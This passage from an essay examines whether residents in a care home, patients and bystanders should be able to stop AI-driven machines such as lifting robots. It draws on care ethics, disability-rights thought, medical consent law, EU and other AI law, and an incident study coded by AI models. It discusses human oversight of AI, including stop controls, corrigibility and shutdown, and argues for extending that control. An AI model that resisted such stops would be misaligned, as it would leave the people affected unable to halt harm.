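The Swiss interviews give the second premise some support. Only the older participants, and neither group of carers, worried that a robot might physically hurt them. One imagined it doing "what hurts me or something and I can't stop it". The evidence is thin, because the robot was Pepper, which talks but does not lift anyone, and the participants had seen it only on video. Still, it suggests that people think of different dangers when the machine will act upon them.

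The premise is false for some of the people who most need lifting. A person whose paralysis has taken away the feeling in her skin may not notice a fold in the sling that is starting a pressure sore, but a load sensor might detect it. The knowledge argument then supports a stop triggered by the sensor, and could even count against her own stop if the home trusted its instruments over her. A professional carer told Wangmo and colleagues that it might be harder to take people's needs seriously "if I have clear facts that contradict them". The knowledge argument therefore has the same weakness as the off-switch game, in which better sensors make her button less useful. The arguments from consent and non-domination avoid this weakness because they do not depend on her being right.

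### The receiver's response in care ethics

In all four arguments, two parties have separate interests and one needs protection from the other. Care ethics starts with the relationship between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces it as a distinct theory to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, who in the 1980s offered a "voice of care" as an alternative to moral theories built on justice and rights. In a reading included in Aiken's *Feminist Ethics*, Noddings describes caring as a "feeling with" the other person. In *Caring* (1984), she added a condition that matters a good deal for robots. However hard the carer tries, a caring relation exists only if the person cared for recognises the care as care.

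The political scientist Joan Tronto turned this into an account of how care works in institutions. Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, restates four phases that she had developed with Berenice Fisher:

- **Caring about:** someone recognises a need.
- **Caring for:** someone takes responsibility for meeting it.
- **Care giving:** someone does the physical work.
- **Care receiving:** someone evaluates how well the care met the need.

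A robot that puts the resident in her chair on time has completed the third phase, but it may not have cared for her well. Her response is the most direct evidence of whether it did. If she says "stop" halfway through, the robot can still act on that response. If it carries on regardless, it ignores the fourth phase, her response to the care, in order to finish the third.

Tronto also lists warning signs that an institution is caring badly. One is that it takes people's needs as fixed. Another is that it excludes care receivers from judgements about their care because they supposedly lack expertise, so staff are likely to take any suggestion from them as "resistance or obstruction". A care home can check its records for this second sign, which is present if its software logs every stop by a resident as a fault or a delay. A stop made because the resident felt embarrassed is not a false stop,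 since she has standing to stop the machine and wanted it to stop.

Still, nothing in the four phases requires a stop switch. A care worker who pauses when the resident winces and asks what is wrong has responded to her without one, and has learned more than a button press could convey. Tronto's own remedy is political. She wants institutions to set aside a place where workers and clients can argue about what people need, and she wants home care workers to be paid to meet and compare difficult cases. On this view the power to stop is a minimum, because it can end a bad lift but someone still has to find out what went wrong.

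In *Love's Labor* (1999), which draws on her life with a daughter who has severe cognitive disabilities, Eva Feder Kittay argued that theories of justice designed for independent equals leave out people who depend on others and the people who look after them. Only people who can speak or press a button can use a right that is exercised in those ways. Kittay's daughter does not speak, so her protection depends on someone who knows her well enough to interpret what she wants. In *The Completion of Care* (2014), Kittay agreed with Noddings that care needs the receiver's uptake, and concluded that people who can receive care graciously have a duty to do so. That duty makes sense towards a care worker with a sore back, but it is hard to see how anyone could owe it to a lifting robot. Replacing the worker with a machine may therefore remove one of the better reasons for putting up with an uncomfortable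 lift.

### Transport or encounter

Aimee van Wynsberghe brought Tronto's ideas into robot design. She treats the moral elements that go with the phases (attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness) as values that designers should build into a care robot from the start. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (2015), she and Filippo Santoni de Sio then asked which parts of care a robot may take over. They distinguish *goal-directed* activities, whose point is a result outside the activity, from *practice-oriented* ones, whose point lies largely in doing them. Surgery is mostly goal-directed, while spending an evening with friends is practice-oriented.

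Lifting a patient can be described as transport, which means raising her at a certain angle, speed and force and setting her down safely. A machine may well do this better than a person. Lifting can also be described as care, because the patient learns to trust the carer, and the carer makes eye contact and notices how she is. In some tasks designers can separate the two. For children having chemotherapy, van Wynsberghe proposed a robot that collects urine samples, a job that can expose nurses to toxins, but only after a nurse has confirmed being there. Transport and care are harder to separate in a lift, because the trust and the observation happen while the patient is being moved.

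Since both descriptions are legitimate, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would leave the choice to the older person. Some people would rather have a machine that enables them to get up than a person who compassionately helps them. Others would reasonably refuse the machine even if it were safer. A stop control suits the first group well, because they would use the robot as a conveyance and the control would be their brake. It does much less for the second group, who object that nobody is there, because a robot that halts promptly when they say "stop" leaves them just as alone.

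They make an exception for nursing homes, where staff and residents depend on shared rules and where, in their view, the home cannot and should not always follow individual preferences. This is convincing when a resident wants two particular nurses at seven every morning, since meeting her request takes staff away from others. A stop takes much less staff time, some minutes and a second attempt, so the reasons for limiting requests apply to it only partly.

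### From one resident to a community

The most developed attempt to apply Tronto's care ethics to AI comes from Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. On a podcast, Green and Tang (2025) announced a book on six design principles they call the 6-Pack of Care. The institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* links the fourth principle, responsiveness, to Tronto's care-receiving phase. Under this principle, a system should adjust its behaviour in response to what the community tells it.

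The project's website, Civic AI, comes close to the language of a stop right when it promises that "the people closest to the pain have the power to hit the brakes". Unlike the knowledge argument, it holds that people have standing because decisions affect their lives, even if their input does not improve those decisions. On corrigibility, it proposes that a caring system would treat its own shutdown as a success, a sign that the community no longer needs it. This idea is attractive for a temporary service but fits the sling badly, because a resident who stops a lift halfway still needs to get up.

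This scheme gives the power to stop a system mostly to communities. Citizens deliberate slowly about limits and about the conditions that should trigger a pause, and systems then run fast within those limits. The best-known precedent is a Taiwanese assembly of 447 citizens on scam advertisements. Tang (2026) reports that advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year and credits this to giving people a voice rather than to a better filter. But Taiwan also passed a law that made platforms jointly liable, and Civic AI cites an investigation which found that Meta rerouted such advertisements to neighbouring countries without such a law. The assembly may have made the law possible, but the liability probably caused much of the fall. An assembly of residents could similarly decide how fast the robot lifts and who may lock its controls, but it could not meet in time to stop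 the robot while it was lifting one of them.

### Directing help and refusing it

Disabled activists have long been wary of the word "care", which they associate with other people running their lives. In 1976 a British group, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, argued that society disables people by the way it treats their impairments. Mike Oliver later named this the *social model* of disability. On this model, a resident's weak voice is an impairment, but she cannot stop the robot lifting her because its manufacturer designed it to take commands only from a staff tablet. The manufacturer can fix this by changing the design.

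The independent living movement, which grew out of Berkeley, California, in the early 1970s, similarly redefined independence as control over the help you get rather than the ability to do without it. In this sense, a woman who cannot dress herself is independent if she hires her assistants and tells them what to do and when. A woman in a care home who can only refuse what the home has scheduled is not independent, even if the home reliably respects her refusals. A stop right would strengthen her ability to refuse, but it would not give her control over the help she gets.

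In *Care-receivers with physical disabilities’ perceptions on having humanoid assistive robots as assistants*, Sørensen, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) show how much this distinction matters to people who live with assistance. They held four focus groups in Norway with 18 physically disabled people aged 18 to 77, all living at home. Eleven had user-controlled personal assistance, a Norwegian scheme in which people choose their own assistants. The participants watched three short films of EVEr3, a 180-centimetre humanoid robot, and discussed what they would want from such a robot.

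The participants mostly talked about starting things. One man got help to shower once a week and said that with a robot he could shower whenever he wanted. Another had waited for carers who never came. A third said that if there were a world championship in waiting, he would have a good chance. One participant hardly ever asked his assistants to scratch an itch and instead thought of something else until it stopped, but he would happily ask a robot. Several longed for time alone. Sørensen and colleagues reported the ability to decide what to do and when as one of their main findings.

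People in the groups disagreed about letting a robot transfer them. One young woman thought it would be nice to hang on the robot's arm while it carried her to her chair and gently put her down. Others would not allow it because they feared falls or pressure sores. Several also rejected robots for catheterisation and bowel care. Those procedures vary from day to day, and the carer has to talk with the person throughout. These participants wanted a continuous conversation in which they could say more than "stop".

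Most preferred to control a robot by voice, and some could not have used buttons or an app. Few liked the idea of a stranger operating it remotely and looking into their homes. One woman suggested that her own assistants could operate it on quiet evening shifts, so that the operator would be someone who knew her.

These interviews are better evidence about what people want from assistance than about stop controls. The participants had never used the robot, and the films showed it cooking and putting away groceries, not lifting anyone. The study also excluded people with severe cognitive difficulties or aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, who would find it hardest to say "stop". *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (Singh and Martin-Hammond, 2026) reports similar findings from a much smaller American project, which held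 workshops with three older adults and six family carers. They understood autonomy mainly as a right to choose where and how voice assistants are used in a care relationship. One carer, worried about health data, wanted the assistant to respond only to registered voices. This restriction is sensible for access to medical records but would be dangerous for a stop command.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, extends the idea of directed assistance to decision-making. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and it obliges states to provide the support they need to exercise it. In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should replace *substituted* decision-making, in which a guardian decides for someone, with *supported* decision-making,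 in which helpers enable the person to decide. Where nobody can establish what a person wants, even after real efforts, the committee asks for the best interpretation of their will and preferences rather than a judgement about their best interests. Some states do not fully accept this position. Canada, for example, reserved the right to continue using substituted decision-making in some circumstances.

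In the care home, supported decision-making changes how staff should respond to an unclear signal. If a resident with little speech stiffens and turns her head away as the sling tightens, staff should ask what she is expressing, including asking someone who knows her and may be able to tell, rather than whether the lift would be good for her. Her signal also raises the separate problem of how far an objection counts when a person lacks capacity under the law.

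### When stopping is the harm

Disabled people have also met AI systems as bystanders. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a wide road when she found a delivery robot blocking the kerb ramp she needed. The lights were about to change, and she was stuck in the road. She described this in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), an essay for CityLab. The robot belonged to Starship Technologies, and the university paused the robot trial. In September 2025 a video from West Hollywood showed a Serve Robotics delivery robot move into the path of a man on a mobility scooter and stop. The two collided.

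A stop button would not have helped Ackerman, because the robot had already stopped and she needed it to move. Engineers often treat halting as the cautious choice, and on an open pavement it usually is. But a robot halted on a kerb ramp blocks the only way out of the traffic for someone who cannot step up a kerb, while other pedestrians can walk around it. The social model explains this difference well, because blocking the ramp restored the barrier that the city had built it to remove.

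Two incidents can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a safe state has to be safe for the people around the machine as well as for the machine and its load. They also suggest that some bystanders need to be able to make the robot clear the way, which is slightly more power than being able to stop it. In the terms used for the care home, this is a very narrow override, since bystanders could not use it to send the robot anywhere in particular or open its lid.

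### Objections

A veto alone can leave a person without care. If the resident stops the lift and the care worker has moved on, she may lie in bed until noon, and after a few such mornings she will learn not to say "stop", leaving her with a right she doesn't use. A stop right must therefore include a claim to another attempt, by another method if necessary. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe ask for something similar when they warn that, without political and economic protection for those who refuse robots, homes will use the machines whatever people prefer. Providing another attempt costs money, and a home that leased the robot because it could not find staff may have no second method to offer. The objection does not defeat the stop right, but it shows that honoring the right costs more than installing a button.

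A second worry is that the button shifts the work of keeping a lift safe onto the person least able to do it. After an injury, the home could say that she had a stop control and did not use it. That would be unfair. In the Norwegian interviews, people who felt like a burden put up with an itch instead of asking for help, and they may put up with a painful strap too, so her silence is poor evidence that a lift is going well. An operator can answer the worry only by treating her button as an addition to its own checks and never as a defence. On Douglas and colleagues' account, whoever decides about the system remains obliged to manage the risk, and giving her a button does not make her the one who decides.

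Operators can also reasonably ask to control what happens, because they are liable if something goes wrong. But people deserve blame only when they were free to act differently. If a resident stops a robot while it is lifting her, the care home is not to blame for the unfinished lift or the missed breakfast. It is still responsible for whether the robot stopped safely, because it chooses and maintains the machine. Operators have a stronger case for control when someone else stops the lift and the halt injures the resident. That is a reason to restrict who else can stop a lift, but it does not justify denying the resident that power.

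Some care ethicists would object to the whole approach. They might say that talk of rights turns a relationship into a contest, and that a good carer would have stopped before anyone had to invoke a right. That is often true between two people who know each other. But Tronto, herself a care ethicist, thinks that conflict is normal in institutions and that they need explicit arrangements for it. Civic AI similarly treats rights as a threshold that people need before they can take part in a relationship. A married couple, for example, can have a good relationship and a legal right to divorce. The objection does show that a care home should not be satisfied merely because its robots obey. If a resident stops most of her lifts, there is a problem that making the robot stop faster will not fix.

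The hardest objection is that some refusals endanger the person who refuses. A resident who stops every attempt to turn her in bed may develop pressure sores that kill her. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe mention the extreme case of a competent person who asks a lifting robot to drop her over a balcony, and note that a human helper would also have to refuse. But a right to stop a machine doesn't include the power to order it to do harm, so refusing to be turned is the more relevant case. Competent adults may refuse treatment even when the refusal is likely to kill them, and it would be odd if they lost that freedom because a machine was doing the turning. Each stop also ends only one attempt, which leaves time for someone to come, find out whether the turning hurts or frightens her, and try again after her painkillers have worked.

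Sometimes no such time exists. If the building is on fire and the robot is carrying her out, halting on the stairs could kill her and the people behind her. An exception for immediate and serious danger seems right, and a human rescuer would claim the same one. But operators could stretch it until it took away most of what the stop right gave her. A home could describe almost any interrupted lift as a danger of falling, so the exception needs a narrow definition, a record of each use, and review by someone other than the operator.

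## Rights to stop in medicine, research and AI law

Patients and research subjects have long had a legal right to stop what others are doing to them, and courts have had to decide when danger overrides that right. The much newer laws on AI give the power to stop a system mostly to the organisation that runs it. Neither body of law neatly fits a resident in the sling of a lifting robot, because she is receiving care from a machine.

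### Experiments and medical procedures

In August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted sixteen defendants, most of them doctors, after a trial over experiments on prisoners and the killing of disabled people. Their judgment set out ten conditions for experiments on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. Point 9 lets the subject end the experiment once continuing "seems to him to be impossible". Point 10 requires the scientist in charge to be ready to end it if there is probable cause to believe that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject.

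Either the subject or the scientist can stop the experiment without the other's agreement. The subject needs no evidence beyond how things seem to him, while the scientist must use skill and careful judgement and cannot take the subject's silence as proof that all is well. This is a precedent for treating the resident's button as an addition to the home's own checks.

Someone who has simply changed her mind would struggle to meet the standard of "impossible", and later rules dropped it. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation (2014) lets subjects withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged for it. American federal rules require researchers to tell subjects that they may leave at any time without penalty and, where relevant, to explain the procedure for leaving in an orderly way. But an experiment is mainly for other people's benefit, so a right to leave it is easy to grant.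 The lift is supposed to benefit the resident, so the law on medical treatment is a closer comparison.

In *Ciarlariello v. Schacter* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of a woman whose doctors were injecting dye into the arteries supplying her brain to find the source of a bleed. Partway through, she began to hyperventilate and told them to stop, and they did. Once she was calm, a doctor asked whether she wanted to finish the test, and she agreed. The next injection left her quadriplegic. The court held that a patient's right to decide what happens to her body includes the right to stop a procedure under way. Doctors must then stop unless the medical evidence suggests that doing so would threaten the patient's life or cause immediate and serious health problems. The woman lost her case because she had validly consented again before the last injection.

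Much of this applies to the lift. The exception depends on the danger of stopping, not the benefits of continuing, so a home could not use it to keep lifting just because the resident would miss breakfast or the robot had nearly finished. The court also recognised that a patient's words may express pain rather than withdraw consent, and it made the doctor responsible for finding out which. A lifting robot would likewise need to pause and ask. To resume the lift, the home would need the resident's agreement, but it would not have to explain everything again unless something important had changed.

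*Withdrawing consent* goes a little further. This guidance from Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, tells doctors to stop as soon as it is safe, explain the consequences without pressing the patient, and make clear that stopping will not compromise her care. The same rule applies to patients who lack capacity and want a procedure to stop because of pain or discomfort. A resident with dementia who said "stop" for either reason would therefore not first have to pass a test of her reasoning. The guidance is professional advice rather than a statute, and it does not cover every objection she might have.

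The danger of stopping can also change during a procedure. 39 Essex Chambers, a set of English barristers, summarise a case in which doctors examining a woman's heart found a life-threatening blocked artery and turned the examination into treatment. A patient who could safely have stopped the examination might, a few minutes later, have been in much greater danger if she left. The same is true on a smaller scale when lifting someone in a sling, where stopping is harmless while the sling is slack but awkward once it has taken their weight.

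An operator might be tempted to wait until a person can no longer object and then call the situation an emergency. LSU Law Center's *Refusal of Care* describes this as an abuse of the emergency exception, and treatment given in this way as battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without permission. A doctor who disagrees with a refusal has to contest it when the patient makes it, in court if necessary. An operator might also be tempted to have the person promise in advance that she won't stop the system. *Ethical Response Needed if Patient Revokes Consent Due to Complications* describes similar proposals in medicine, called "Ulysses contracts", in which a patient agrees to persevere through setbacks. They are meant for cases such as transplants, where abandoning treatment wastes a scarce organ, and even there they would be difficult to enforce. A clause of this kind in a care home's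 admission form would be harder to enforce.

In all these cases, the right depends on a person hearing the patient and choosing to obey, and the Canadian court did not have to consider a procedure in which nobody was listening to the patient.

### Switching off a defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest, monitors the heart, and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm, without anyone deciding each time that it should. The shock can save a life, but it is painful, and in someone who is already dying it may only make the last hours worse.

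The Heart Rhythm Society, an American professional body, said in a 2010 consensus statement that a patient with capacity may have her defibrillator switched off whether or not she is terminally ill, even if she is likely to die without it. The Society regarded this as refusing treatment, not as assisted suicide. A clinician who objects on grounds of conscience need not do it personally but should find a colleague who will. The right comes from the general law on refusing treatment, so it did not need a statute on defibrillators.

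A patient with an implanted defibrillator usually cannot switch it off herself. A clinician does so with a programming unit, or suspends the shocks by holding a magnet over the implant. In most models, the magnet works only while it stays in place and leaves any pacemaker function running, so it can stop one action without changing anything else about the machine.

The right to have a medical device switched off is easy to lose when someone else has to bring the equipment to do it. In 2004 Nathan Goldstein and colleagues interviewed the next of kin of 100 people who had died with a defibrillator. Clinicians had discussed switching it off in only 27 cases, mostly in the last few days of life. Eight patients had received shocks in the minutes before they died. Any of the patients could have asked for the device to be switched off, but most may not have known this. The study is old and relies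 on relatives' memories, and practice has probably improved since.

### Benefits that continue during a dispute

Some American law on public benefits lets a person pause a decision before anyone has determined whether it is wrong. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not end someone's welfare payments without first giving them a hearing. If the state stopped paying first, an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting to prove their eligibility. The court limited this protection six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which allowed the government to end disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need.

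Under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, a state must usually send notice at least ten days before it cuts a service. A recipient who asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect generally keeps the service until the decision. She does not have to show that she is likely to win, but if she loses, the state may try to recover the cost of the continued service.

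Arkansas strained this kind of protection when it changed how it allocated home care. Until 2016, nurses used their judgement to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed. The state then began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their answers to a questionnaire, and each group received a set number of hours. Nurses still asked the questions but could no longer change the number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

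Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and during the lawsuit it emerged that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly. The error affected hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours. In May 2018, more than two years after the cuts began, a state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm. The judge did so on procedural grounds, because the state had not properly told the public that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement.

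Here a recipient who wants to "stop" the system wants her carer to keep coming. She needs to halt the change, and the safe state is her previous number of hours. Using this kind of stop is also easier for her than disputing the algorithm, because she knew that nobody would be there to help her to the toilet in the afternoon, even though she could not have found the error in the code.

The protection does not help a new applicant, who has no earlier hours to keep. A current recipient benefits only if she receives the notice in time and understands it, and she may not ask for the protection for fear of having to repay the money.

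### What AI law gives the people affected

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button, but the deployer chooses who uses it. Article 14(4)(e) obliges the provider to build in the button, which must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The deployer, here the care home, must assign the job of stopping the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The home may also give the resident a button, but the Act doesn't require it.

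| Article | Who it concerns | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | The overseer | Ability to stop the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26(5) | The deployer | Duty to suspend use if there is reason to think it presents a risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26(11) | People about whom certain high-risk systems make or assist decisions | Notice that the deployer is using the system | 2 December 2027 |
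| 86 | People significantly affected by such a decision | An explanation of the system's role | 2 August 2026 |
| 85 | Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act | A complaint to the authority | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, these obligations apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as education, employment and access to benefits, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Articles 85 and 86, which are in a different chapter, kept their original date. But Article 86 covers only decisions by Annex III systems, and the rules that classify those systems don't apply until December 2027, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

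The complaint is a fairly weak remedy because, as Perez points out, it depends on an infringement of the Act rather than on harm, and the authority only has to take it into account. The resident's best way to stop the robot may be Article 26(5). If she tells the home that the robot hurts her, she may give it reason to suspect the kind of risk that obliges it to suspend use. The manager would then stop the robot on her behalf, some days after the lift that hurt her.

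It is also doubtful that a lifting robot would fall under these provisions. The 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the Act's main regime for high-risk systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write a set of the Act's requirements into machinery law. These should apply by August 2028. They include Article 14, so the overseer should keep the stop button, but not Article 26, which contains the home's duty to suspend use. However, manufacturers usually sell patient hoists as medical devices, and the Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Makers of ordinary hoists generally assess their own. A robot that chooses for itself how to lift someone might need outside assessment, depending on its design.

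An older rule that is not about AI may give her more. Under the EU's Machinery Directive (2006), a machine that lifts people should generally let the people it is carrying control its movement up and down, and their controls must override all others except an emergency stop. The law on medical devices applies such requirements where they are more specific than its own. The rule suits a worker on a raised platform better than a frail patient, and it allows other solutions where safety requires them, so a manufacturer could argue that a confused resident might lower herself onto the floor. But the manufacturer would need a safety reason for leaving her without a control, and could not simply assume that the controls belong to staff.

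EU data protection law gives people some real powers to stop, but only over the use of their data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone who has consented to the use of her data can withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Where an organisation relies on its own legitimate interests instead of consent, a person can object and require it to restrict its use of her data while it considers whether its reasons outweigh hers. The resident's roommate could use this right against the robot's camera if the home relies on those interests. It would be odd if the roommate could pause the use of her picture more easily than the woman in the sling could pause the lift.

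Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. When a care worker orders a lift, the decision is probably not solely automated, so Article 22 would not apply.

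From January 2027, Colorado will give consumers a right to human review after an adverse outcome from a consequential automated decision. The operator has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". How useful the review is will depend on the reviewer. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) warns that lawmakers often respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process without considering how the two will work together. A reviewer with ten minutes and no power to depart from the score would be in a similar position to the Arkansas nurse.

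### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own frameworks, and found that seven contain binding requirements about stopping. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts cover stopping a system in operation. The others cover stopping a service or its use. California's act, for instance, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

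The count leaves out the provision that most resembles a stop right. China's measures on human-like interactive services, which took effect in July 2026, require a provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit. Perez records this in a supplement but does not count it, because the system keeps running for everyone else. That makes sense in a study of how to halt dangerous systems, but a resident who says "stop" wants the robot to halt for her and doesn't mind if it lifts the man next door. "Seven out of forty" is therefore a poor measure of what the law gives to individuals. On Perez's own evidence, though, a better measure would hardly show the law to be more generous. Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and none requires the operator to end a conversation with a user in distress, though three forbid the operator to discourage the user from taking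 a break.

Perez's sharper complaint is that AI law relies almost entirely on what the regulated company knows and reports, whereas railways and escalators let ordinary people raise the alarm or stop the machine. In Perez's words, the new regimes are "writing the bystander out as a source of legally valid knowledge". This slightly overstates the problem in the EU, where anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain. But the criticism holds while a machine is operating, because none of these laws requires a company to stop it when a bystander calls out that it is crushing someone.

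Perez's remedy for physical equipment is close to a general right to stop. The manufacturer would have to fit a clearly marked manual control, independent of the AI, that anyone present could use to start a safe stop without a password or technical knowledge. His example is a child alone in a kitchen who sees smoke from an overheating oven controlled by an AI agent, but has no account. The proposal seems plainly right for an oven, since an unnecessary stop would only delay dinner. But a visitor could stop a lifting robot for no good reason and leave the resident hanging, so the case for such a control there depends much more on how safely the robot can stop.

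### Review, pause or halt

Perez doubts that being able to stop a model is useful to people who challenge its decisions about loans or grades, because he thinks they want the decision reconsidered. He would stop a model only if it makes systematic errors.

He is right about most loans. An applicant whom a bank has turned down has no loan to protect, and switching off the bank's model would not give her one and would only delay the other applicants. Having a competent person review her file again could help her.

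The case of grades is less clear. In the summer of 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and it lowered almost 40% of them. Students protested against the algorithm itself, and the government abandoned it four days after the results came out. Reviewing tens of thousands of grades individually would have been slow, with university places at stake, and of little use if each reviewer had applied the same formula. This fits Perez's exception for systematic errors. But those students were contesting their grades, and they did want the model halted. They knew the problem was systematic because they all got their results on the same morning and could compare them. People whom an algorithm turns down one at a time, and who don't know each other, can't make that comparison.

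Home-care recipients in Arkansas needed a remedy between a review of their cuts and a halt to the algorithm. A review alone would have left Tammy Dobbs with 32 hours of care a week until it was finished, and halting the algorithm statewide took a lawsuit. A recipient's immediate need is a pause in the decision's effect on her, while the algorithm keeps running for others. Such a pause is worth having when a decision takes away something a person already has and a later correction could not make up for the loss. For example, back payment can partly repair a missed welfare cheque, but it can't replace the help with washing that someone needed last month.

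By this test, the lift is an extreme case. A review next week might lead to a better sling, but it could not undo the minute when the old one was digging into her hip.

### What was missing in recorded incidents

Perez's study of AI incidents gives some idea of whether law or engineering is the bigger obstacle to stopping a system. Two AI coders, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, recorded what had stopped each system, whether a stop would have been feasible, and what was missing when a feasible stop had not been provided. Perez fixed the questions in advance, left out incidents where AI played only a minor part, and resolved the coders' disagreements by his own judgement or by set rules.

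Perez counts 972 of 1,213 incidents (about 80%) as having no stop, including those in which the operator withdrew the system only afterwards. One example is a security robot that ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016 and continued its patrol, though the mall took its robots out of service within days.

Of those 972 incidents, 340 had a stop available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop could have existed but did not, because 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for one and 126 lacked the technology.

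The four-to-one ratio depends heavily on a coding rule. Perez classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Claude cited this rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thought the real obstacle was detecting deepfakes would classify many of these harms as technical. The two models also agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents before Perez resolved their differences. When he re-examined 24 hard or high-stakes cases on which they had agreed, he changed five.

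The opposite pattern for physical harm is based on 13 legal gaps and 51 technical ones. It is weaker evidence about care robots than it seems, because only nine of the 51 technical incidents involved robots, too few to show much about what would stop a machine that is holding somebody. Another 18 involved chatbots that had, for example, encouraged self-harm or given bad medical advice, and 15 involved vehicles.

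The study was not designed to show how often affected people tried to stop a system. Its categories cover technical cutoffs, company decisions, platform cutoffs, court orders and orders by public authorities, with no separate category for a halt by the person being harmed. Successful stops are also likely to be missing from the database, because a robot that puts a resident down when she says "stop" does not make the news.

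### Recommending a shutdown and ordering one

After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state adopted a rule on refinery shutdowns. Any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Perez uses the rule to show how the law can recognise that the person who sees a danger may not know how to shut the plant down safely.

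A care home could copy this arrangement by having the resident recommend a stop and the care worker order it. This is roughly what already happens when the robot obeys only a staff tablet, except that the home would have to guarantee the resident's right to speak up and make sure someone with authority was listening.

The reasons for the refinery rule mostly don't apply to the resident. A badly ordered refinery shutdown can endanger colleagues and neighbours who had no part in the decision. Stopping a lift mainly affects the person in the sling, and a well-designed robot can work out for itself how to put her down. The refinery worker also has some protection if the operator ignores his recommendation. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him, so he can at least refuse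 to go near the unit. The resident can't walk away from the robot, so if she could only recommend a stop, she would have less protection than the worker.

The rule makes more sense for the roommate or a visitor. Either might notice that a strap has slipped, but they aren't in the sling and may not know whether stopping would make things worse. Letting them recommend a stop while a trained care worker decides is a reasonable compromise, but only if the care worker is in the room to hear them.

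Even a trained person can misunderstand a warning. During a toxic gas leak at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control room alarms signalled high pressure. Staff blamed the pressure on a long-standing problem with liquid in the pipes, and four workers died. A care worker who hears the same resident say "stop" every morning could easily make the same kind of mistake on the morning when the strap has slipped.

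## What happens when patients, residents and passengers get a stop control

Whether residents would use a stop control sensibly is partly an empirical question. A care home manager might expect them to halt every lift at the slightest discomfort, or visitors to press the button for fun. There seems to be no published trial of a stop control on a lifting robot, but women having mammograms, older people with monitoring devices at home, and passengers on escalators and trains have had comparable controls, in some cases for more than a century.

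### Women who control their own mammograms

During a mammogram, a plate presses the breast flat while the machine takes an X-ray. The pressure reduces radiation scatter and makes the picture clearer, but it often hurts. In *Mammography self-compression yields similar image quality*, a news report for radiologists, Allegretto mentions earlier research in which 25% to 46% of women gave pain as a reason for not returning for screening. A radiographer normally decides how hard the plate presses, but in self-compression the woman sets the pressure with her own control.

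Mammography is like the lift in that a machine applies force to someone's body for her benefit, and the procedure works only if it goes far enough. If people stop a machine they control as soon as it becomes unpleasant, women who control their own compression should stop while the breast is still too thick, and the images should be poor.

In *Self-compression Technique vs Standard Compression in Mammography*, Henrot, Boisserie-Lacroix and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 549 women aged 50 to 75 at six French cancer centres either to control the compression themselves or to leave it to the radiographer. They had decided beforehand that self-compression would be acceptable if it left the breast less than 3 millimetres thicker than standard compression did. The average difference was 0.17 millimetres, and the upper limit of the estimate was 1.89. The women who controlled the plate used more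 force than the radiographers in all four standard views. Their median pain score was 2, against 3 in the other group, though the middle half of the scores ran from 1 to 5 in both. Image quality did not differ between the groups.

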